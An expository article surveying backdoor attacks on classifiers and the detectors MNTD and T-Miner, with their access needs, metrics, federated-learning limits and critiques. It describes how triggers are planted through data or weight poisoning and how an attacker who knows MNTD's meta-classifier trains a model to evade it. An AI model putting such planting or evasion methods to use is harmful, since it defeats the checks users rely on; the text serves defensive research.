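# Backdoor detectors MNTD, T-Miner, PICCOLO and AttenTD: what access they need and why federated learning withholds it

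## Backdoors, model-level detection and federated learning

A backdoor, or Trojan, is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that makes it give an output of an attacker's choosing whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger may be a patch of pixels in an image, and in text it is usually a word or short phrase. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect. In a classifier, the label the attacker chooses is called the target class.

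Between 2019 and 2022, several research groups built tools that check a trained classifier for backdoors, including MNTD, T-Miner, PICCOLO and AttenTD. All four were designed on the assumption that someone has a model and wants to know whether it is safe to use. Federated learning, in which many parties train one shared model without pooling their data, weakens that assumption to a degree that depends on what the central server can access.

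### One word in a film review

*T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A sentiment classifier labels a review that calls a film "graceless and devoid of merit" negative, with 91% confidence. When the word "screenplay" is added before "merit", the same classifier labels the review positive, with 95% confidence. The extra word makes the sentence slightly odd, but the review is still negative.

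Attackers usually plant such a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker picks a trigger, inserts it into some negative reviews, changes their labels to positive and adds them to the training set. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels. The altered reviews are full of complaints, and the trigger is the only thing in them that reliably accompanies the label "positive", so the easiest way to fit them is to let the trigger outweigh the rest of the text.

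An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning very little of the training data. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, trained an LSTM (a network that reads text word by word) on 10,000 IMDB film reviews. Their longest trigger was a fifteen-word sentence about watching a 3D movie with friends. With 100 poisoned reviews, 1% of the training set, the model classified 95.47% of the negative test reviews containing this sentence as positive. A five-word trigger reached 81.96% with 100 poisoned reviews and 96.76% with 200. The attacker knew nothing about the model or the training procedure and needed access to only a small part of the training data. Because the trigger appeared at random positions in the poisoned reviews, the attacker could later insert it wherever it read naturally.

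An attacker can also tamper with a model before its eventual user trains it. Many users build a text classifier from pre-trained weights (the numbers set by training) that someone else has published, then train the model a little further on their own task, which is called fine-tuning. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, altered the published weights so that a backdoor survived fine-tuning. Their triggers were rare strings such as "cf" and "bb". Inserting "cf" into one negative review raised the classifier's confidence in a positive label from 0.10% to 100%.

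Measuring accuracy on held-out test data, the natural check on a new classifier, does not reveal the backdoor because the test reviews do not contain the trigger. Dai and Chen's backdoored model scored 84.37% on clean film reviews, against 84.50% for a model without the backdoor. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MNTD, reports a similar result on another set of film reviews, with 74.69% for clean models and 74.48% for backdoored ones. Nobody would notice so small a gap, especially without a clean version of the model for comparison. One of Kurita and colleagues' poisoned models even did slightly better than the clean one.

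Attackers make backdoors harder to notice by choosing triggers that rarely appear in ordinary text, since a trigger like "the" would activate constantly and cause visible errors. Defenders also can't feasibly test every possible phrase. Azizi and colleagues expect triggers of one to four words, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 100 million ordered pairs and 10<sup>16</sup> four-word sequences.

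The standard measure of how well a backdoor works is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Only inputs that belong to another class should count, and *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of backdoor attacks that several federated clients carry out together, defines the rate that way. Including inputs that already belong to the target class can greatly inflate the rate. For example, suppose a clean classifier has 90% accuracy on both classes, the target class is positive, and an arbitrary word that has no effect is inserted into 200 positive and 200 negative reviews. The classifier labels 180 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones positive. The success rate over all 400 reviews is 50%, even though there is no backdoor. Over the 200 negative reviews it is 10%, which is the model's error rate. Because clean models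 make errors, their success rate is not zero even when only inputs from other classes count. Kurita and colleagues measured 4.2% for their clean model.

### Checking the data, the inputs or the model

Dataset-level detection searches the training set for poisoned samples. For text, *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) presents a method that aims to identify poisoned reviews without trusted data or knowledge of the trigger. Input-level detection checks each input for a trigger while the model is in use. STRIP, a method from image classification, blends the incoming picture with others and checks whether the predictions change. A trigger tends to override the rest of the picture, so a prediction that stays the same through all the blending is suspicious.

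Model-level detection examines a finished model and classifies it as a whole as either backdoored or clean, before anyone relies on it. MNTD, T-Miner, PICCOLO and AttenTD all work this way.

Xu and colleagues prefer model-level detection for two reasons. An attacker who edits a model's weights directly leaves no poisoned data to find, and an input filter slows every query, whereas a model needs only one examination. Both points seem right, but the second depends on the examination being correct, because no later check will catch a backdoor it misses. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that model-level detection is harder, because the defender has neither a poisoned sample nor a triggered input to look at and must find signs of a trigger that may be almost anything.

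A more practical reason is that the defender often gets only the model. These detectors were originally meant for models downloaded from a repository or bought from a supplier. Xu and colleagues have in mind a marketplace operator who vets the models on sale, or a customer with too little data or expertise to train a good model. Azizi and colleagues describe a user who outsources the training or downloads a pre-trained model. The American intelligence research agency IARPA built its TrojAI programme around the same situation. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that organisations take models from vendors and open repositories and can often see little or none of the training data.

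They also write that hidden triggers are not currently turning up in the wild, and that most public cases are academic demonstrations or fairly crude attempts. The threat could still be real, but the evidence on how well detectors work comes from backdoors that researchers planted themselves. TrojAI alone produced 19,264 models for testing detectors, about half of them with a backdoor.

What a detector requires, from the model and from the person running it, varies a good deal. The possible requirements are:

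- output probabilities, i.e. the probability that the model gives to each class for any input the defender sends;
- weights and gradients, the gradients being the derivatives that show how the output changes when the input or a weight moves slightly;
- hidden activations or attention: the intermediate numbers inside the network, including how strongly each word in a transformer (the now dominant type of language model) draws on every other word;
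- clean data, meaning correctly labelled inputs without triggers;
- the vocabulary, the list of words or word pieces that the model can read;
- knowledge of the architecture, such as the type and number of layers;
- computing time, for each model and sometimes for long preparation before the first one;
- a single model to examine.

A defender with black-box access can only send inputs and read output probabilities. A defender with white-box access has the weights and can use them to compute gradients, activations and attention. More access can make up for less data, and vice versa. T-Miner uses white-box access and no clean data, while MNTD needs a small clean dataset but only black-box access in most of its tests.

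The last item on the list is that a model exists to inspect, which papers rarely state because it is obvious in the original settings. Xu and colleagues distinguish defenders by what they assume about the attack, what access they have to the model, whether they can see the training data and whether they need clean data. They don't list the existence of a model, and for a marketplace or a customer they had no reason to. But the weights have to form one complete classifier that runs on its own, and they have to stay fixed for as long as the verdict is meant to hold.

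### How to count a detector's mistakes

A model-level detector typically scores each model and flags those whose scores cross a threshold. A false positive is a clean model that the detector flags, and a false negative is a backdoored model that it doesn't flag.

Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four clean ones 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags the clean model at 0.7 (a false positive) and misses the backdoored one at 0.4 (a false negative). Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes only the false positive, and lowering it to 0.35 removes only the false negative.

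AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the backdoored model scores higher in 11 of the 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. The exception is the pair in which the backdoored model scores 0.4 and the clean one 0.7. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly gives 1.

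TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident wrong probabilities very heavily, and later switched to AUC. Reese and colleagues recount that the early detectors often gave the right verdict with badly calibrated probabilities, and that the teams then spent much of their time on calibration and on tricks such as clipping extreme values. AUC depends only on how a detector's probabilities rank the models, so it does not penalize poor calibration.

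A high AUC also does not show a customer where to set the threshold, and it does not depend on how common backdoors are. Test collections tend to be about half backdoored (Xu and colleagues used 256 clean models and 256 backdoored ones for each attack), while nearly all the models in a real repository are presumably clean. If a repository held 1,000 clean models and 10 backdoored ones, a detector that caught 9 of the 10 and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean models would raise 59 alarms, of which 50 would be false.

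False positives were a major problem even in TrojAI. A poorly trained model that often confuses two classes looks much like a backdoored one. So does a sound model for which someone has found an adversarial example, an input altered at test time to cause an error. Reese and colleagues also describe "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary training data and that an attacker could exploit without planting anything. It is not entirely clear that flagging a natural Trojan should count as a false positive.

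Xu and colleagues report AUC, while Azizi and colleagues report accuracy, the share of correct verdicts under a fixed decision rule, so their headline figures are not directly comparable.

### One round of federated averaging

In federated learning the training data stay with the clients, which may be anything from smartphones to whole organisations. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a set of clients $S_t$ and sends them the current global model, whose weights are $w_t$. Client $i$ trains this model on its own data, arrives at new weights $w_{i,t}$, and sends back the difference $u_{i,t} = w_{i,t} - w_t$. That difference is the client's update. The server then adds a weighted mean of the updates to the old global model:

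$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i \in S_t} p_i\, u_{i,t}, \qquad \sum_{i \in S_t} p_i = 1.$$

The share $p_i$ is commonly client $i$'s fraction of the training examples used in the round. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives every client the same share and adds a global learning rate that controls how far the model moves in each round. With ten clients, equal shares and a full step, each client shifts the global model by a tenth of its own update.

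The server cannot see how a client trains, and the client can return any update, so it can train on poisoned examples and have the result averaged into the shared model. Averaging dilutes the update, but the client can compensate by scaling it up before sending it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that one attacker selected in one round was enough to reach 100% accuracy on the backdoor task.

Like the seller of a backdoored model, the attacker wants normal accuracy on clean inputs and the target class on triggered ones. The defender, however, faces many updates and a new global model every round. If the system uses a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation, the server can access only the sum of the updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also describe systems that keep learning from their clients throughout deployment, so the global model is never final. A malicious client that was not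 selected in one round may be selected in a later one, after a scan has cleared the model.

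## MNTD: a classifier trained to recognise backdoored models

MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) treats backdoor detection as a classification problem in which each example is a whole neural network. The defender trains several thousand small models, called shadow models, and plants backdoors in half of them. The defender then trains another network, the meta-classifier, to tell the two halves apart, and applies it to the suspect model.

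MNTD is based on a privacy attack called property inference, in which an attacker who obtains a trained model tries to learn an unpublished fact about its training data, for instance whether most of the people in it were women. The attacker trains one batch of shadow models on data with this property and another on data without it, then trains a classifier to tell the batches apart. Three of MNTD's six authors, Qi Wang, Carl Gunter and Nikita Borisov, had co-written a property inference paper in 2018. Xu and colleagues used the same procedure to train a classifier that detects whether a model contains a backdoor.

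Training such a classifier is difficult because the defender, unlike a property inference attacker, doesn't know what to look for. The trigger, the target class and the way the attacker planted the backdoor are all unknown. Earlier work on property inference also relied on the model's weights, and Xu and colleagues wanted a detector that needs only the model's outputs. They used what they call jumbo learning to handle the unknown attack, and query tuning to work without the weights. Query tuning resembles an earlier method for working out the structure of black-box models.

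### Two thousand invented attacks

Jumbo learning invents a random attack for each backdoored shadow model. One formula describes all of these attacks. It turns a clean input $x$ with label $y$ into a poisoned input $x'$ with label $y'$:

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha x\big), \qquad y' = y_t.$$

The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. The mask $m$ is 1 where the trigger covers the input and 0 elsewhere, $t$ is the trigger's pattern, $\alpha$ its transparency and $y_t$ the target class. The formula mixes trigger and input where $m = 1$ and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. With $\alpha = 0$ the trigger is a solid patch. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a pixel of brightness 0.2 under a trigger pixel of brightness 1 becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, a change that is easy to overlook.

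For image tasks, the mask covers the whole picture in a fifth of the draws, with a transparency between 0.8 and 0.95. In the other draws it is a square of 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels at a random position, solid a quarter of the time and otherwise with a transparency between 0.5 and 0.8. The pixel values, the target class and the share of the dataset to poison, from 5% to 50%, are also random. The defender adds poisoned copies of that share to the clean data and trains a model on the result.

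Xu and colleagues repeated this 2,048 times. They also trained 2,048 clean shadow models, which shared the same data and differed only in their random starting weights, plus 256 models of each kind for validation. The defender in their experiments had 2% of the original training set, while the attacker's models trained on a separate 50%. With so little data, the shadow models were much less accurate than the models under inspection. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they reached 39.31% accuracy, against 61.34% for the clean models under inspection. MNTD can work with inaccurate shadow models as long as a backdoor changes their outputs in much the same way as it changes those of a real backdoored model.

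Xu and colleagues also tested an easier design as a baseline, which skips the invented attacks, trains only clean shadow models and flags any model that looks different from them. Its results were erratic, ranging from near-perfect on one set of electricity data to no better than guessing on film reviews.

### Ten queries, one hundred numbers

The meta-classifier cannot take a network as its input directly, so MNTD describes each network by its answers to a fixed set of $k$ queries. If $f_i$ is the $i$-th shadow model and $X$ is the set of queries $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the description consists of all the output vectors joined end to end:

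$$\mathcal{R}_i(X) = \big[\,f_i(x_1)\,\|\,f_i(x_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,f_i(x_k)\,\big] \in \mathbb{R}^{ck},$$

where $c$ is the number of classes. Xu and colleagues use ten queries. In a ten-class task each query returns ten numbers, one per class, so the description has 10 × 10 = 100 numbers, however many weights the network has. The meta-classifier, a small network with two fully connected layers, turns them into a single score, and a higher score means that a backdoor is more likely.

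Ten arbitrary queries would not do well, because a backdoored model gives nearly the same answers as a clean one on most inputs. MNTD therefore searches for informative queries while it trains the meta-classifier. With $\theta$ for the meta-classifier's weights, and $b_i$ equal to 1 for a backdoored shadow model and 0 for a clean one, it solves

$$\min_{X,\,\theta}\ \sum_i L\big(\mathrm{META}(\mathcal{R}_i(X);\theta),\, b_i\big),$$

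where $L$ is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the score departs from the correct label. The queries start as random noise. In each step they pass through a shadow model, the joined outputs pass through the meta-classifier, and the penalty yields gradients for both $\theta$ and the pixels of the queries. Gradient descent adjusts both and leaves the shadow models alone. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the finished queries showed small local patterns and did not look like digits. Xu and colleagues suspect that this reflects the small triggers in most of the invented attacks. With untuned queries, detection AUC fell by as much as 30%.

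Computing these gradients requires the weights of the shadow models, which the defender has because it trained them. The defender needs only ten queries to the model under inspection.

### What the defender must have

MNTD needs black-box access to the model under inspection, a small set of clean data for the same task and, in most of the experiments, knowledge of the model's architecture. It does not need the original training data.

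Xu and colleagues define black-box access as reading a model's output probabilities, but their released code needs slightly more. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, reproduced the code and report that it uses logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities in its last step. A service that returns only probabilities doesn't supply these. A defender could probably get around this easily by training the meta-classifier on the logarithms of the probabilities, since each logarithm equals the logit up to a constant that is the same for every class.

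The gap is wider for text because gradient descent can change a pixel's brightness gradually but cannot gradually turn one word into another. A language classifier first converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that can vary continuously, so MNTD tunes its queries as embeddings and feeds them in after the layer that does this conversion. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this requires white-box access to the embedding layer. The tuned embeddings need not correspond to any words, so a defender who can only submit text cannot send them. The film-review experiment also used a pre-trained embedding layer that stayed fixed during training. If all the models share such a layer, a tuned embedding has the same meaning in each of them, which would not hold for models that adjust their embeddings as they train.

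MNTD's assumptions about the attack lie in the ranges from which jumbo learning samples attack settings, although Xu and colleagues also say that it makes none. Much of their evaluation measures how well MNTD detects attacks outside those ranges.

### Results on nine combinations of task and trigger

Xu and colleagues give AUC as a percentage, so 50% is no better than chance. The table also includes their results for MNTD-robust, a variant designed to resist attackers who know how the detector works.

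| Task | Trigger | MNTD | MNTD-robust | MNTD-robust, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | patch | 99.77% | 99.37% | 88.54% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | blended | 99.99% | 99.54% | 81.86% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | patch | 91.95% | 96.97% | 94.83% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | blended | 95.45% | 84.39% | 75.60% |
| Spoken commands | short sound | 99.90% | 96.61% | 88.86% |
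| Spoken commands | blended | 99.83% | 91.88% | 90.45% |
| Electricity use | a few hours | 98.10% | 99.92% | 97.27% |
| Electricity use | blended | 99.98% | 99.97% | 88.79% |
| Film reviews | one or two words | 89.23% | 96.81% | 94.78% |

Plain MNTD's mean score is 97.1%. Its lowest score, 89.23%, was on film reviews, where a rival method called Spectral Signature scored 95.70%, though that method has to read the training data. It isn't clear that text caused the low score. On the same task, MNTD-robust scored 96.81%, and plain MNTD scored 94.32% on a split trigger, "yes" at the start of the review and "oh" at the end, that never occurred among the invented attacks. The evidence on text is also limited, since it comes from one small convolutional network on one two-class task, and 2% of that training set is only about 190 sentences.

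MNTD also performed well on attacks unlike those it was trained on. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts every input to the next class, so a 3 is classified as a 4 and a 4 as a 5. Every backdoored shadow model had a single target class, yet AUC stayed above 98% on the digits, the photographs and the electricity data. Neural Cleanse, which looks for one class that inputs from all other classes can be moved into with a very small change, scored about 52% on the two image tasks. MNTD scored between 92.78% and 99.99% on attacks that manipulate a trained model or hide a backdoor until the user fine-tunes the model.

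MNTD's performance dropped more when the model under test had an unfamiliar architecture. Xu and colleagues took six well-known image networks, trained the detector on shadow models of five and tested it on the sixth, using a task of classifying pictures of dogs and cats. AUC ranged from 81.25% to 89.84%. The defender had 10% of the training data here instead of 2%, and each figure rests on only 16 clean and 16 backdoored models. But the detector was trained on just 64 shadow models per architecture, and Xu and colleagues expect that more would help.

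They also replaced the matching clean data with data from other collections. When USPS digits replaced MNIST, AUC hardly changed (98.82% for patches and 99.57% for blended triggers). For CIFAR-10, they hand-picked ten classes from a different photograph collection, using rockets and camels in place of aeroplanes and horses, which it lacked. AUC fell from 91.95% to 83.41% for patches and from 95.45% to 93.78% for blended triggers. These drops are modest for such a crude substitute, which suggests that the clean data does not always have to match the task closely.

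### Fourteen hours, then milliseconds

Each shadow model for the digit task took about 12 seconds to train on one graphics card, and the meta-classifier took 125 seconds. Training all 4,096 shadow models and the meta-classifier therefore takes 4,096 × 12 + 125 = 49,277 seconds, or just under 14 hours. After that, checking a model takes 2.63 milliseconds.

Neural Cleanse needs no preparation and took 57 seconds per model, so MNTD is faster overall only after roughly 860 models. Those models must all perform the same task, because each new task requires new shadow models. MNTD therefore suits a marketplace with a thousand digit classifiers, or conceivably a federated server checking many clients' models, much better than a customer who has downloaded one model. A defender can shorten the preparation by training fewer shadow models. Xu and colleagues got good results on two image tasks with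 128 clean and 128 backdoored shadow models, and *BadEncoder* (2021), which applied MNTD to classifiers built on pre-trained image encoders, used only 200 of each.

Qiu and colleagues object that training a well-converged ResNet50, a much larger image network, takes only about an hour, so users might as well train the model themselves rather than trust a supplier. This objection doesn't account for the user's lack of data. Xu and colleagues assume a user who has 2% of the training set, and the CIFAR-10 models trained on that much data were right 39% of the time.

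The 12-second figure is also for a very small network. If fine-tuning a large transformer took ten minutes, 4,096 runs would take 28 days.

### An attacker who knows the detector

An attacker who has the meta-classifier and its queries can train a backdoored model to score as clean. Xu and colleagues tried this and report that it always worked, with a negligible loss of accuracy and attack success. A defender can keep the meta-classifier secret, but relying on secrecy is risky.

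In MNTD-robust, the defender instead gives the meta-classifier random weights, leaves them fixed and tunes only the queries. The defender draws new weights at inspection time, so the attacker cannot know them while preparing the model. The defender can reuse the shadow models, so a new draw requires repeating only the short second stage of training.

Against an attacker who prepared in this way, MNTD-robust still reached a mean AUC of 89%, with a low of 75.60% on photographs with blended triggers. On ordinary backdoors, it scores about one point lower than standard MNTD on average, and 11 points lower on those same photographs. In this test the attacker drew one random meta-classifier and trained the backdoored model to evade it. An attacker who trained against many meta-classifiers might do better.

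### Later tests and the trouble with training time

In other researchers' tests, MNTD's performance ranges from good to useless. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a study of backdoors in malware classifiers, reports one of the good results. Using 2,304 clean and 2,304 backdoored shadow models, MNTD reached an AUC of 91.9% on 128 clean models and 128 with conventional backdoors.

Qiu and colleagues found two serious faults, the first of which concerns the threshold. In practice, a defender has one model and needs a cut-off score to decide whether it has a backdoor. The released code uses the median score of the test models, which works when half of them have backdoors, as in the experiments, but a defender with one model can't calculate that median. Qiu and colleagues used the median score of the training models instead, and accuracy was between 49.8% and 52.5% in every trial. The training medians lay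 between −4.69 and 0.03 and the test medians between 1.60 and 17.39, so almost every model, clean or not, was classified as backdoored. A high AUC did not reveal this fault because AUC depends only on how the scores rank the models, and the ranking can be right even when all the scores have shifted.

The second fault affects the ranking itself. In the original experiments, clean and backdoored test models all trained for four epochs (passes through the data). When Qiu and colleagues trained the clean CIFAR-10 models for eight epochs and changed nothing else, AUC for patch triggers fell from 96% to 50%. Smaller batches, which mean more training steps per epoch, also raised the scores of clean models. They then trained 40 networks with a larger architecture, VGG11, until they converged. AUC was 43.2% with equal training and 13.3% when the clean models trained for twice as many epochs as the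 backdoored ones. Guessing would give 50%, so 13.3% means that the meta-classifier quite consistently ranked clean models as more likely to be backdoored than the backdoored ones. Qiu and colleagues conclude that it seems to respond more to how well a model has converged than to whether it has a backdoor.

The original settings make this more plausible. The shadow models trained for 100 epochs on 2% of the data and the test models for 4 epochs on 50%. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in batches of 100, both come to 1,000 steps for a clean model, so Qiu and colleagues broke a very close match. Jumbo learning also adds its poisoned copies to the clean data instead of replacing any of it. A backdoored shadow model therefore gets more steps than a clean one, about 28% more on average if the code follows the published algorithm. A meta-classifier could lower its error just by detecting how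 long a model was trained. This is an inference from the procedure, not a measured result, but it fits the direction of every effect that Qiu and colleagues observed.

Their tests are somewhat harsh. The VGG11 experiment changed the architecture as well as the training, and Xu and colleagues handle unfamiliar architectures by training on several others. The eight-epoch experiment gave extra training to the clean models only. Still, a defender usually doesn't know how long a supplier trained a model, so a detector whose results depend on training length is unreliable. The defender could vary the training length across the shadow models, as jumbo learning varies the triggers, but would probably need more shadow models.

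*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) found that MNTD performed at chance level, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper tested backdoors that stay dormant until someone quantises the model, which means rounding its weights to 8-bit integers so that it fits on a small device. On 20 clean and 20 backdoored VGG16 networks, MNTD had an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 49.6% before quantisation and 46.5% after it. Before quantisation the trigger has no effect, so it is hard to fault MNTD for missing the backdoor. After quantisation the backdoor is active and MNTD should have caught it, but rounding also changes the logits on which the meta-classifier depends. Ma and colleagues add that MNTD was unreliable on conventional backdoored models too, but give no figures. The paper shares six authors with the study by Qiu and colleagues,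 so the two should not count as separate confirmations.

*Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) reports the same pattern for a new type of backdoor. MNTD wrongly flagged close to half of the clean models and missed close to half of the backdoored ones. The paper gives the same explanation, a mismatch in training settings.

So the 97% figure is best read as applying to defenders who can closely imitate the training of the model they inspect. For them the method seems to work, and the malware study supports this.

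### Learned detectors since MNTD

The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes two early methods closely related to MNTD. Universal litmus patterns, like MNTD, use learned queries and a classifier on the resulting logits. The other method records which single-pixel changes most affect a network's predictions and classifies that record. Transfer between architectures is still a research topic for this family of detectors. It is the main aim of *ArcGen* (2025), which takes MNTD and the litmus patterns as its two examples of learned black-box detection.

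A defender with white-box access can train the meta-classifier on weights instead of outputs, and several TrojAI teams did. Reese and colleagues describe detectors that compute simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the spread and the largest singular values, and pass them to a standard classifier. One of these detectors reached an AUC of 99% in two malware rounds but 72% in the third, and it reached 95% on language processing but 75% on object detection. A linear classifier trained directly on the weights scored 90% to 96% in one object detection round, depending on its configuration, but 51% to 56% in another, where the best other detector reached 93%.

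A network's hidden units can be reordered without changing what it computes, so two equivalent models may have their weights in a completely different order. This makes it harder to detect backdoors from weights, a problem MNTD avoids by using outputs. Sorting the weights in each layer by size removes the difference. On digit classifiers with random starting weights, sorting raised the linear detector's AUC from 54% to 87%. On models fine-tuned from pre-trained weights, it lowered AUC, in one case from 100% to 80%, presumably because their units were already in the same order and sorting discarded useful information about position.

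Like MNTD, weight classifiers need a labelled collection of clean and backdoored models, but some later TrojAI rounds supplied only one of each. Detection also got worse as the inspected models grew, which Reese and colleagues attribute to larger networks having more room to spread a backdoor across. Weight classifiers output only a score and do not reveal the trigger. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion, the approach PICCOLO takes, was arguably the most successful in the competition, especially for the larger models.

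Some recent work still probes the model but drops the meta-classifier. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) feeds random vectors into the head, the final part of an image classifier, and looks for a class that receives unusually high average confidence. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a narrower detector called PEFTGuard, which examines only the small add-on modules that people now often train instead of a full language model.

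MNTD is poorly suited to generative language models because they return text rather than a score for each of ten classes. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) prompts such a model repeatedly and counts a detection when at least one reply is clearly malicious or abnormal. If a prompt activates the backdoor with probability $q$, then at least one of $R$ independent attempts activates it with probability $1-(1-q)^R$. If a harmless prompt never activates the backdoor, $q$ is zero and repeating the prompt does not help.

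## T-Miner: generating text that exposes a trigger

To search for a trigger, T-Miner trains a text generator to edit inputs until the suspect classifier changes their label, then examines the words the generator added. If the classifier has a backdoor, some of those words probably come from the trigger. Unlike MNTD, T-Miner needs no shadow models.

T-Miner examines one pair of classes at a time. A trigger would make the model classify text from the source class, such as negative reviews, as the target class, such as positive reviews.

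### A generator trained on nonsense

The defender has no real reviews, so T-Miner makes fifteen-word inputs by drawing words at random from the classifier's vocabulary. One begins "injection remainder severed wipe pessimism". The suspect classifier then labels each input. These labels mean nothing to a human reader, but the generator only has to learn which changes to the text alter them.

The generator is an encoder-decoder. The encoder compresses a sequence into a list of numbers, and the decoder uses that list to write a new sequence one word at a time. The decoder also receives a signal specifying the new text's intended class. Azizi and colleagues took this design from research on text style transfer, in which a model might rewrite a negative sentence as a positive one while keeping most of its content. The design suits backdoor detection because an attacker also keeps most of a text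 and adds only a few words.

The generator first practises on 100,000 unlabelled sequences, which it learns to reproduce. T-Miner then connects it to the suspect classifier and trains it on 5,000 labelled sequences to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L_G = \lambda_R L_R + \lambda_C L_C + \lambda_{div} L_{div},$$

with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.03.

The reconstruction loss $L_R$ is the cross-entropy between the input and the output, and it keeps the edits small. Without it, the generator could replace the whole text with words typical of the target class, which would not help detect a backdoor.

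The classification loss $L_C$ is the cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction for the edited text and the target class. It trains the generator to make edits that change the label. To train on this loss, T-Miner needs gradients from the classifier's output back to the generator, and these would be blocked if the decoder picked a single word at each position. The decoder therefore gives the classifier a blend of all the words in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities.

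Both of these losses come from the style-transfer work. A generator could satisfy them with a different edit for every input, whereas a trigger works on all inputs. Azizi and colleagues added the diversity loss $L_{div}$ to make the generator reuse the same words. For each training batch, T-Miner subtracts the inputs from the outputs, keeps only what the generator added, and computes the entropy of the additions. In simplified form, if $p_j$ is word $j$'s share of all the additions in the batch,

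$$L_{div} = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

Suppose the generator adds one word to each of four sequences. If it adds four different words, each word's share is 1/4 and the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. If it adds the same word each time, the loss is zero.

Azizi and colleagues tested how much this third loss matters by setting its weight to zero and running T-Miner on 50 backdoored models. It missed 16, whereas the full version missed none in the main test. For seven of the 16, the generator produced no trigger words. For the other nine, it produced trigger words only in phrases too weak to pass the next step.

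### From added words to a verdict

After training, T-Miner feeds the generator 1,000 random sequences from the source class and records the new words in each output. In the sequence quoted above, the generator replaced "bernard" with "nail" and "whisky" with "suspense", which gives the candidate phrase "nail suspense". One of the triggers in the study was "nail biting suspense".

The simplest way to generate text is greedy search, which takes the most probable word at each position, but one bad choice can spoil the words that follow. T-Miner therefore also tries replacing each word in a candidate with each of the five most probable alternatives at that position, leaving the other words unchanged. A three-word candidate thus yields up to 15 more.

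The second part of T-Miner, the identifier, inserts each candidate at a random position in 200 random sequences from the source class and discards any candidate that moves fewer than 60% of them to the target class. A candidate that works on random sequences may not work on real text, so Azizi and colleagues compared the two. A 60% success rate on random sequences corresponded to a rate between 52% and 97% on real texts, depending on the task.

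The remaining candidates may not be triggers, because clean classifiers also have phrases that change the label of most inputs, which Azizi and colleagues call universal adversarial perturbations. They expected triggers to produce more unusual activations in the classifier's last hidden layer than these phrases do. The identifier therefore compares the candidates' activations with those for 1,000 random phrases of similar length that the classifier also assigns to the target class.

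T-Miner first compresses the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), keeping 95% of their variance. For the restaurant-review models, this reduced 6,400 numbers per phrase to between two and five. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups phrases that have enough close neighbours and marks isolated ones as outliers. T-Miner flags the model if it finds even one outlier.

DBSCAN requires a distance within which two points count as neighbours. Azizi and colleagues follow a published method for choosing it, but in the released code the user must enter the value by hand. A wrong value could change the verdict, since a larger distance leaves fewer outliers.

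In one restaurant-review model, the trigger was "white stuffed meatballs". The generator recovered only "stuffed", which it combined with other words in phrases such as "goto stuffed wonderful". This phrase changed the label of 98% of the random sequences, so it passed the filter. The word "wonderful" presumably helped push the text towards a positive label, but the phrase still contained enough of the trigger for its activations to be an outlier, and T-Miner correctly flagged the model.

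Such partial recovery was typical. In the main test, the generator found at least one trigger word in every backdoored model. It recovered all 60 one-word triggers, but it recovered in full only 16 of the 60 two-word triggers, 2 of the 60 three-word triggers and none of the four-word triggers. Finding one word is enough to flag a model. Azizi and colleagues also suggest using recovered triggers to identify and block people who send them, but one word out of four would be a poor basis for that.

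### What the defender must have

T-Miner requires full white-box access. Azizi and colleagues assume the defender has the classifier's architecture, weights, biases, internal activations and vocabulary. The generator needs gradients from the classifier, and the identifier needs its last hidden layer.

*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), which introduced AttenTD, groups T-Miner with methods that treat the model as a black box. It also criticizes T-Miner for not investigating how a backdoor works inside the network. That criticism describes T-Miner fairly, but a defender with only black-box access cannot run T-Miner as designed.

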